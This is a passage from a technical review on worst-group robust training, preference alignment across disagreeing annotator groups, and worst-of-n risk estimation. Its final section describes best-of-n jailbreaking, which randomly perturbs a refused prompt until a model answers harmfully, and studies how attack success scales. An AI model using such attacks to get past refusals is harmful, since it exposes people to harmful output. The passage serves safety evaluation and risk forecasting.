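The theory behind this concerns linear classifiers. Once a classifier separates the training data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, and its boundary moves towards the one farthest from the nearest examples. That boundary depends only on the positions of the examples, so weighting them differently doesn't change it. With the usual loss, a well-classified example with margin $m$ contributes about $e^{-m}$, so multiplying its weight by ten has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Margins grow without limit during training, so this difference matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formalized the argument for deep models, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments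 with the same outcome.

In Byrd and Lipton's tests, an $\ell_2$ penalty restored some of the weighting's effect, because it stops the parameters from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of the weighting therefore depends on a penalty that developers usually set for other reasons.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, as group DRO's do. The argument is easiest to follow in a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Suppose there are two examples, $x_1 = (1,0,0)$ with target 1 and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$ with target 2, and the parameters start at zero. Every gradient step adds a multiple of each example to the parameters, whatever the weights. The only sum of such multiples that fits both targets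 is $(1,1,1)$, so training can't reach other solutions, such as $(1,2,0)$. The weights affect how quickly each example is fitted, but not the final parameters.

Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks, provided the weights on the training examples settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. They also show that a penalty helps only if it is large enough to lower training accuracy noticeably. They conclude that reweighting methods as a class cannot deliver robust generalisation. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which describes where training ends up if it runs forever. The example weights still affect a model stopped after one epoch.

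Fixed group weights can also work poorly. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled all groups equally often, worst-group accuracy came close to group DRO's on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI it was 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training. The network fitted the rarest group extremely well at the expense of the others. For convex losses, they prove that some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as the worst-case objective, but finding those weights requires solving the worst-case problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In their two-example counterexample, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

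### Throwing data away

Idrissi and colleagues tested a cruder approach. They deleted examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this left 224 of the 4,795 training images, and worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, slightly above group DRO's 87.1%. On CelebA, which shrank to about 3% of its original size, worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, slightly below group DRO's 86.9%. Each pass through the data took about an eighth as long.

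Deleting examples removes some of the points that determine the boundary, so its effect does not fade as the effect of weighting examples does. When Idrissi and colleagues trained without early stopping or a strong penalty, the subsampled models lost an average of 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy across four datasets, while group DRO lost 10.3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can help a classifier of this kind when the features have heavy tails.

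MultiNLI is the exception again, with 68.9% for subsampling and 78.0% for group DRO. Negation words occur in only 7% of its training examples, so the shortcut is mild and a network has to learn much more than that. Removing the shortcut by balancing the six groups discards 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can shift weight flexibly without discarding data. If they are right, the simple methods look strong partly because Waterbirds and CelebA are easy, a possibility they also raise.

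### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers have extracted. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether ordinary training fails to produce the right features or produces them but weights them badly in the last layer. They trained a network normally on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. Even a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the original test images.

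Their remedy is to train a network normally, then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Fitting the new layer takes minutes on one GPU, and the only setting to tune is the strength of the regularization penalty.

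The comparison with group DRO is somewhat uneven. The new layer learns from a balanced dataset drawn from the validation data, which gives it extra examples of the rare groups, whereas group DRO uses the validation data only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such examples should train on them. They also found that retraining on held-out data works significantly better than reusing the training data, which makes sense if the network has already memorised the training data.

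Sometimes the network has not learned the features that last-layer retraining is meant to recover. In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues joined each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that perfectly predicted the label throughout training, and the network learned much less about the photographs. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

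### Adding noise to the gradient

If memorisation is the problem, other ways of making it harder should also work. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example barely alters the distribution of trained models. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *What You See is What You Get* that it also limits the average gap between a model's behaviour on training data and on test data, including the gap in accuracy on small groups. This bound is loose at practical settings. When the privacy parameter $\epsilon$ is 2, where smaller means more private, the bound allows a gap of about 76 percentage points. In their CelebA experiments, however, the actual gap shrank as privacy increased.

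Private training clips large gradients and adds random noise to them. Kulynych and colleagues dropped the clipping, which gives up the privacy guarantee, and used the noise alone in place of an $\ell_2$ penalty. The noise can work as a regulariser for group DRO, but not reliably. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.9% to 78.0% on MultiNLI and from 67.3% to 71.3% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model labels as toxic or not. It fell from 84.5% to 83.3% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 56.4% on a set of wildlife photographs.

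The next table compares the methods. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy after a slash where reported. Tuning differed between papers, so small differences between rows from different papers mean little.

| Method | Tested by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 / 97.0 | 47.8 / 94.9 | 66.4 / 82.8 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Sagawa and colleagues | 88.0 / 95.1 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 64.8 / 81.2 |
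| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| Ordinary training | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| Deleting data to balance groups | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
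| Group DRO with gradient noise | Kulynych and colleagues | – | 83.3 | 78.0 |

### Mislabelled examples and outliers

Regularisation does not help if the hardest examples are hard because they are mislabelled. A good model has a high loss on a mislabelled example, and a worst-case objective gives more weight to high losses. If 5% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses in the dataset, they get 5% of the weight in the average loss but 25% in CVaR over the worst 20% of examples.

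Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *DORO* on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They used CVaR and a related objective, neither of which needs group labels. Both did worse than ordinary training, on average and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down throughout training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. When Zhai and colleagues deleted the 1,000 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, both methods became stable and accurate.

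Deleting the hardest fifth of the data makes any task easier, and *Contextures* (2025), which reviews the same experiments, acknowledges that not all the deleted examples were outliers. In a second, more convincing test, Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This barely affected ordinary training but badly damaged both worst-case methods.

The proposed remedy, DORO, sorts each batch by loss, ignores a small fraction of examples with the highest losses, and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. It was more accurate and more stable than the plain version on the original COMPAS data. But a rare group can look exactly like outliers. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of their training set, so a filter that drops the highest-loss 5% of examples could drop all of them.

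Group DRO has some protection against bad examples because it averages the loss over a whole group, so it cannot upweight a single example. But its groups usually depend on the label, so mislabelled examples from a large group can end up in a small one. CelebA has 66,874 dark-haired men and 1,387 blond men. If annotators marked just 1% of the dark-haired men as blond, about a third of the men labelled blond would be mistakes, and group DRO would put a large weight on them.

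### Where the group labels come from

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the labels can be imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

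Group labels matter even more for choosing a model than for training one. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their comparison, this time selecting each method's settings by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to. Group DRO lost 14.9 points of worst-group accuracy across the four datasets, and ordinary training lost 15.6. This also limits the benefit of methods that train without group labels. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. It averaged 74.1% on the worst group, barely above the 73.5% of well-tuned ordinary training, and it still needed a validation set with group labels.

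The selection problem looks easier on Waterbirds than it is, because the validation set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the rare groups are well represented. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation data are as skewed as the training data.

### Small and uncertain groups

Even with correct labels, a small group may represent its population poorly. If a model is right on 90% of a population, its accuracy on 56 examples has a standard error of four percentage points. Group DRO does not account for this uncertainty when it uses each group's training loss, though recent work has tried to.

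In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) add a second worst case inside each group. Before every update, their algorithm alters each training example to raise its loss, with a penalty for moving it far from the original. It then computes group losses on the altered examples and updates the weights as group DRO does. They tested it on census records of 47,621 people, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups combined race with income, and the smallest had 501 people. To make the training and test data differ, they made education levels uniform in the training data and kept their natural frequencies in the test data.

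Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% for ordinary training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. Mean accuracy across the six groups was 55%, 70% and 71%, respectively. The five-point gain in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the new method's standard deviation of six points, so this test alone is weak evidence. The gap was wider when Konti and colleagues varied the mix of education levels in the test data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped to between 40% and 45%, while their method stayed at 60% or above. The search for altered examples took 100 gradient steps per example at every update, which is feasible for their small network but would require a great deal of compute for a large one.

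Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, examine how reliable the solution itself is. Their linear classifier learns from several labelled sources, such as hospitals, and must work at a new site that has only unlabelled data. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve, but they show that these estimates may not. If two sources are nearly alike, a slightly different sample can move much of the weight from one to the other. If one source receives almost all the weight, the solution is at the edge of the allowed range, where the usual theory does not hold. They construct valid intervals by solving the problem many times with small random perturbations, but their theory does not cover neural networks.

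## Can worst-group training serve people who disagree?

Every Waterbirds photograph has one correct label, so a network that recognises birds by their shape does well on all four groups. But when people who judge a language model's answers want different things, a change that helps one group can hurt another. Worst-group training can stop a model from neglecting a small group, but it is much less clear whether it can also settle a conflict between groups.

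### How a minority vanishes from the average

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons, so the reward model fits the overall share of people who chose each answer.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Reinforcement learning then maximises the score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are $4^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the model gives B 20% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $4^{10}$ to 1, so it gives B about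 once in a million answers.

If each person gets a benefit of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other, always answering A gives the highest average benefit, 0.8, but gives the minority nothing. Maximin training, which maximises the benefit of the worst-off group, produces a model that answers A half the time and B half the time. Both groups then get 0.5, so the average falls to 0.5. If a compromise answer is worth 0.7 to everyone, maximin training produces a model that gives that answer, while average training still produces one that answers A. Worst-group training is much more attractive when such a compromise exists.

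### One reward model per group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model cannot fit groups with different preferences. Write $\phi^*$ for the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u^*$ for those of a model fitted to group $u$ alone. Then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. In an 80/20 population the bound is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. A second theorem carries the mismatch over to the language model, which must fall short of the best model for that group.

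The remedy is to learn several reward models without knowing who belongs to which group. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. Each training step then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

Separate reward models remove the averaging error, but one language model still has to serve everybody. The method also requires scores to be comparable across reward models. Preference comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so adding 5 to every score from one model would fit the data equally well but could change which group counts as worst off.

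In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the two preferences are compatible, the test shows whether a method neglects the minority, but not how it handles groups whose preferences conflict.

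A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on minority comparisons fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 50 prompts before and after training. The table gives win rates over the original model in percent, first for the majority and then for the minority.

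| Pair of user groups | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The minority gained 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 baseline, and the majority lost nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the mixture of reward models from an even split of users, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. The minority gained 8, 2 and 3 points over that baseline. With 50 prompts, the two smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

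### Group robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an answer's reward, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

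Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest average DPO loss over known groups. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation.) The algorithm draws a comparison at random from the whole dataset, so large groups come up more often. If the comparison belongs to group $g$, with $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons, the group's weight changes to

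$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big)$$

The algorithm rescales the weights to add up to one, then takes a gradient step on the comparison, multiplied by $q_g N/N_g$. A group with 20% of the data comes up in a fifth of the draws, but the factor $N/N_g$ makes each draw count five times, so the group's size gives it no advantage or disadvantage. As with ordinary group DRO, the convergence proof applies to the average of the iterates when the losses are convex.

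Each prompt also names the user's group, so in the 80/20 example the model can answer A to one group and B to the other, which satisfies everyone. The worst-group objective then serves only to make the model learn each group's wishes about equally well, and no longer determines whose wishes prevail.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of their group-robust method with a squared-error loss. Over five runs, the worst country's loss was lower and its accuracy higher than with the non-robust version, and the gap between countries shrank. The method shifted weight to the two countries where the model had done worst before preference training. But the training data treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so it ignored the preferences of even a 45% minority within a country. Ramesh and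 colleagues add that the method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

Training only on the worst-off group also discards the information in the other groups' rewards. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared three ways of combining group rewards: the average, the minimum, and an adaptive rule that gives lagging groups more weight but never drops a group. When they trained three small models to match the spread of opinion in different countries, the adaptive rule gave the highest average and the highest worst-group score every time, even though the minimum rule is the one designed to raise the worst-group score. On one US survey task, however, the minimum rule gave the smallest model a higher average score than the adaptive rule did (0.823 against 0.780). All these tests used a second model's predictions of each group's opinions in place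 of real people.

### When one group keeps the weight

Suppose one group of annotators picks between two answers at random. No model can get its loss on this group below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A second group is consistent 95% of the time, and the model's loss on it is 0.40 but could fall to 0.20. The worst-case objective depends only on the first group's loss, which is already as low as it can go. With a step size of 1 and equal starting weights, 16 updates to both weights give the random group 99% of the total. The second group's loss could rise to 0.69, no better than guessing, without making the objective worse.

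*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) reported this problem in models trained on a mixture of topics. When trained for the worst topics on the raw loss, the models concentrated almost entirely on difficult ones such as long news stories. The remedy is to subtract a baseline from each group's loss, ideally the lowest loss achievable for that group. In the example, the random group's excess loss is then 0 and the consistent group's is 0.20, so the weight moves to the consistent group, which can still improve.

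Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that measuring errors against a baseline can change which model is preferred. In one example, the first data source always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both. Predicting 0.3 gives expected squared errors of 0.04 and 0.29, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-case loss therefore favours 0.6, even though it is 0.5 away from the first source's mean and 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means (0.1 and 0.5). Regret is the amount by which a prediction's error exceeds the lower of the two errors for that source. The worst regret is 0.03 for predicting 0.3 and 0.21 for predicting 0.6, so minimising it favours 0.3.

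Training a separate model for each group to get its baseline takes a lot of compute. *DRPruning* (2024) instead extrapolates each domain's loss curve to the end of training and subtracts the predicted final loss. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a related correction in reinforcement learning by comparing each response's reward with the rewards of its own preference group.

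Using a baseline can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two groups. Model A has a loss of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second. Model B has a loss very slightly above 0.5 on the first group and 0.4 on the second. Model C has losses of 0 and 1, so the baseline for the first group is 0. Minimising the worst regret selects model A, even though model B is much better for the second group and only very slightly worse for the first.

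Subtracting a baseline from each group's loss doesn't settle a conflict either. If the 80% and the 20% are each perfectly consistent, a model trained for either group alone could bring that group's loss close to zero, so subtracting that baseline changes almost nothing. With worst-group training, a model that cannot tell the groups apart still gives A and B equally often, and both losses are 0.69. The result would be the same if the minority were 1%.

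### Worst cases without group labels

Developers often don't know which groups their annotators belong to, or whether future users will resemble those annotators. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues address this in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) by minimising the DPO loss under the worst distribution of comparisons within a set distance of the training data. One version measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in effect gives high-loss comparisons more weight. This version cannot recover preferences that nobody in the dataset expressed, and it is vulnerable to mislabelled comparisons, as Zhai and colleagues found for CVaR. The other version uses Wasserstein distance, which also lets the comparisons themselves change.

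Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences from one reward model, then evaluated them on different objectives. Ordinary DPO got worse under this shift, and both robust versions did better. In their theory, which covers a simplified class of models, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

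Other methods restrict what may shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers shifts in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers only shifts in the preference labels, on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but leaves human preferences noisy. If the labels in the 80/20 example may shift by ten percentage points, training treats A's support as 70%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model then gives B about once in 4,800 answers instead of once in a million, which still hardly represents the minority. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines shifts in groups, prompts and labels, each with its own limit. It reports results better than or competitive with earlier methods, and its error bound depends on the size of the smallest group.

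Another use of the worst case is to protect against mistakes in the reward model. Reinforcement learning tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and compares three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models score one answer 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4 and another 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the first has the higher mean (0.9 against 0.57) but the lower minimum (0.3 against 0.5). Taking the minimum avoids an overestimate as long as at least one model does. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one shared network with several output layers worked as well as a full ensemble and needed less memory and training time.

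Taking the minimum score across several reward models uses the same formula as MaxMin-RLHF, but here a low score indicates a possible error rather than an unhappy group. If all the reward models are trained on the same pooled comparisons, they all learn the majority's preferences, so taking their minimum does not help the minority.

### Grouping prompts by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. During training, the algorithm tracks how often the model solves each problem at least once in eight attempts, and sorts the problems into bins by that rate. Problems move between bins as the model improves. The algorithm also keeps a running average of each bin's loss and enlarges the GRPO updates for bins with a high average.

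They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 14,000 problems. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the first method raised the share of benchmark problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. A second method kept the weights equal but gave some bins more attempts per problem, without changing the total number of attempts, and did about as well. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they somewhat overstate the performance of every method.

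The weights concentrated on problems that the model could sometimes solve. Unlike random annotators, hopeless problems did not absorb all the weight. The choice of loss may explain this, because the loss is the GRPO objective rather than the failure rate, and GRPO's scores are all zero when every attempt at a problem fails. In a smaller test, plain group DRO still concentrated the weight on about 12 groups and raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 37.7%. Smoothing the losses spread the weight over about 24 groups and raised accuracy to 39.6%.

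Easy and hard problems also do not conflict the way people do. Both methods improved every benchmark average Panaganti and colleagues report, so there was no worse-off majority to compensate.

### Fairness or a veto

The argument for maximin is that averaging rewards policies that neglect a minority to benefit the majority. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that if a policy gains some amount on most preferences and loses the same amount on a share $\varepsilon$ below one half, the average still favours it. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the benefit of its worst-off member. Under maximin, a small group does not need to protect itself by supplying more comparisons, which it cannot do.

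The objection is that worst-group training gives the worst-off group a veto. Suppose one model gives 1% of users a benefit of 0.50 and everyone else 0.90, while a second model gives the 1% a benefit of 0.51 and everyone else 0.52. Maximin picks the second, so 99% of users lose 0.38 so that 1% can gain 0.01. Maximin also doesn't distinguish unreasonable demands from reasonable ones.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest minimising a weighted sum of the worst group's loss, with weight $\chi$, and the average loss, with weight $1-\chi$. This limits the veto, but somebody has to choose $\chi$. In the 80/20 example with benefits of 1 and 0, the best policy jumps from always answering A to splitting evenly between the two answers when $\chi$ passes 0.375.

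Another response is to compare the groups on a different measure. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the choice of a model as a bargain between groups, measuring each group's gain over a simple baseline as a fraction of the most it could gain. They used age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Minimising the worst regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement, but left white workers worse off than under the baseline, at −74%. Maximising the worst relative improvement gave both groups 57%. This rule guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, which seems a sensible minimum for any bargain, but it still ignores the groups' sizes.

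All these rules depend on who draws the groups. A person can belong to several groups at once, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that treating every combination of $K$ groups separately can create up to $2^K$ learning problems, each with little data. More groups also make the worst result look worse by chance. If a model is right 70% of the time for each of 20 groups and the test has 100 questions per group, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 61%. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) rewrote prompts and compared the worst-group gains with a chance baseline. Every gain that passed its checks shrank or disappeared when the prompt was used with another model.

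## What changes when only the worst of n samples counts?

A language model samples its answers at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. An attacker who can keep asking needs the model to comply only once. Worst-of-$n$ scoring and training therefore count only the worst result among $n$ sampled attempts.

If each attempt fails with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is

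$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 0.1%, this is about 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000.

The formula can overestimate the chance of failure when some prompts fail more often than others. Suppose 1% of prompts have a failure rate of 10% and the rest never fail, so the average rate is still 0.1%. If each of 1,000 attempts uses a freshly drawn prompt, the chance of at least one failure is still 63%. If all 1,000 attempts use the same randomly chosen prompt, the chance is only about 1%, because a failure is almost certain if the prompt is vulnerable and impossible if it isn't. For repeated attempts on one randomly chosen prompt, putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure.

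Correlated attempts have a similar effect. An attacker may reword a prompt and sample several answers to each version. Suppose the model fails 2% of the time on half of the versions and never on the other half. One answer to each of 100 versions gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, while 100 answers to one version give only 43%, since the attacker may have picked a version on which the model never fails.

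### How attack success grows with the number of attempts

In best-of-n jailbreaking, the attacker makes small random changes to a refused prompt and samples answers until one is harmful. (The attacker's best sample is the defender's worst.) *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that the ASR per case, the share of prompts broken within $N$ attempts, roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

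When most prompts are already broken, the left side is close to the share still unbroken. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts would halve that share. The fit worked well across many models and types of input and allowed forecasts from a tenth of the samples.

The formula for a single prompt, however, predicts a much faster, exponential fall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on individual prompts, using the original attack data for 159 of them. The power law appears only in the average, because a few prompts have extremely low success rates. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of prompts still unbroken after $N$ attempts is $1/(N+1)$, or 1% after 99 attempts. If every prompt had a success rate of one half, the share after 99 attempts would be about $10^{-30}$. One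 model, Llama 3 8B, had no such hard prompts. The attack broke every prompt within its budget, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this explanation into a forecasting method. The method fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for rates between 0 and 1, to the success rates of different prompts. Under this distribution, the share of prompts still unbroken after $N$ attempts falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on how many prompts are very hard to break. If 60% of prompts are broken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. The method had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points when predicting the ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. Feng and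 colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival attack when each had one attempt, but better when each had 15.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) later found no fixed power law. Biroli fitted a statistical model of attack success to at most 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful prompts, then ran a separate attack with 10,000 versions per prompt. A power law would be a straight line on a log-log plot, but the measured curve kept getting steeper, with its slope rising from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's model assumes a different distribution of success rates, with fewer extremely hard prompts than a Beta distribution has. For two Qwen models, its forecasts of the share of prompts left unbroken were typically off by a factor of about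 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the method of Feng and colleagues. A power law fitted to a small test can therefore make an AI model look safer against large numbers of attempts than it is.

Biroli's curve became exponential at very large $N$ because of the test set. Once nearly every prompt is broken, the hardest one determines the rest of the curve. The change comes later with a larger test set, so it is weak evidence about the model.

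These results all concern independent attempts. *GPT-Red* found that an attacker does better with the same number of queries if it refines each attempt after seeing the last.

### Forecasting failures that testing misses

Even without an attack, repeated sampling exposes failures that a normal test misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many samples it would need to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000,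 about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the target model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each sampled answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% under the original model and 10% under the altered one, 500 samples from the altered model will contain about 50 copies of it. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or 0.01%. In their tests, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure rate by several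 orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

Other methods don't need an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but keep moving the sampling budget towards partly written answers that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a chain has five steps and each has a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened, the whole chain has a probability of $10^{-5}$.

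Developers also need to know about requests that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the failure probability $p_i$ of each query in a small test set. If a deployment answers $n$ queries once each, its chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

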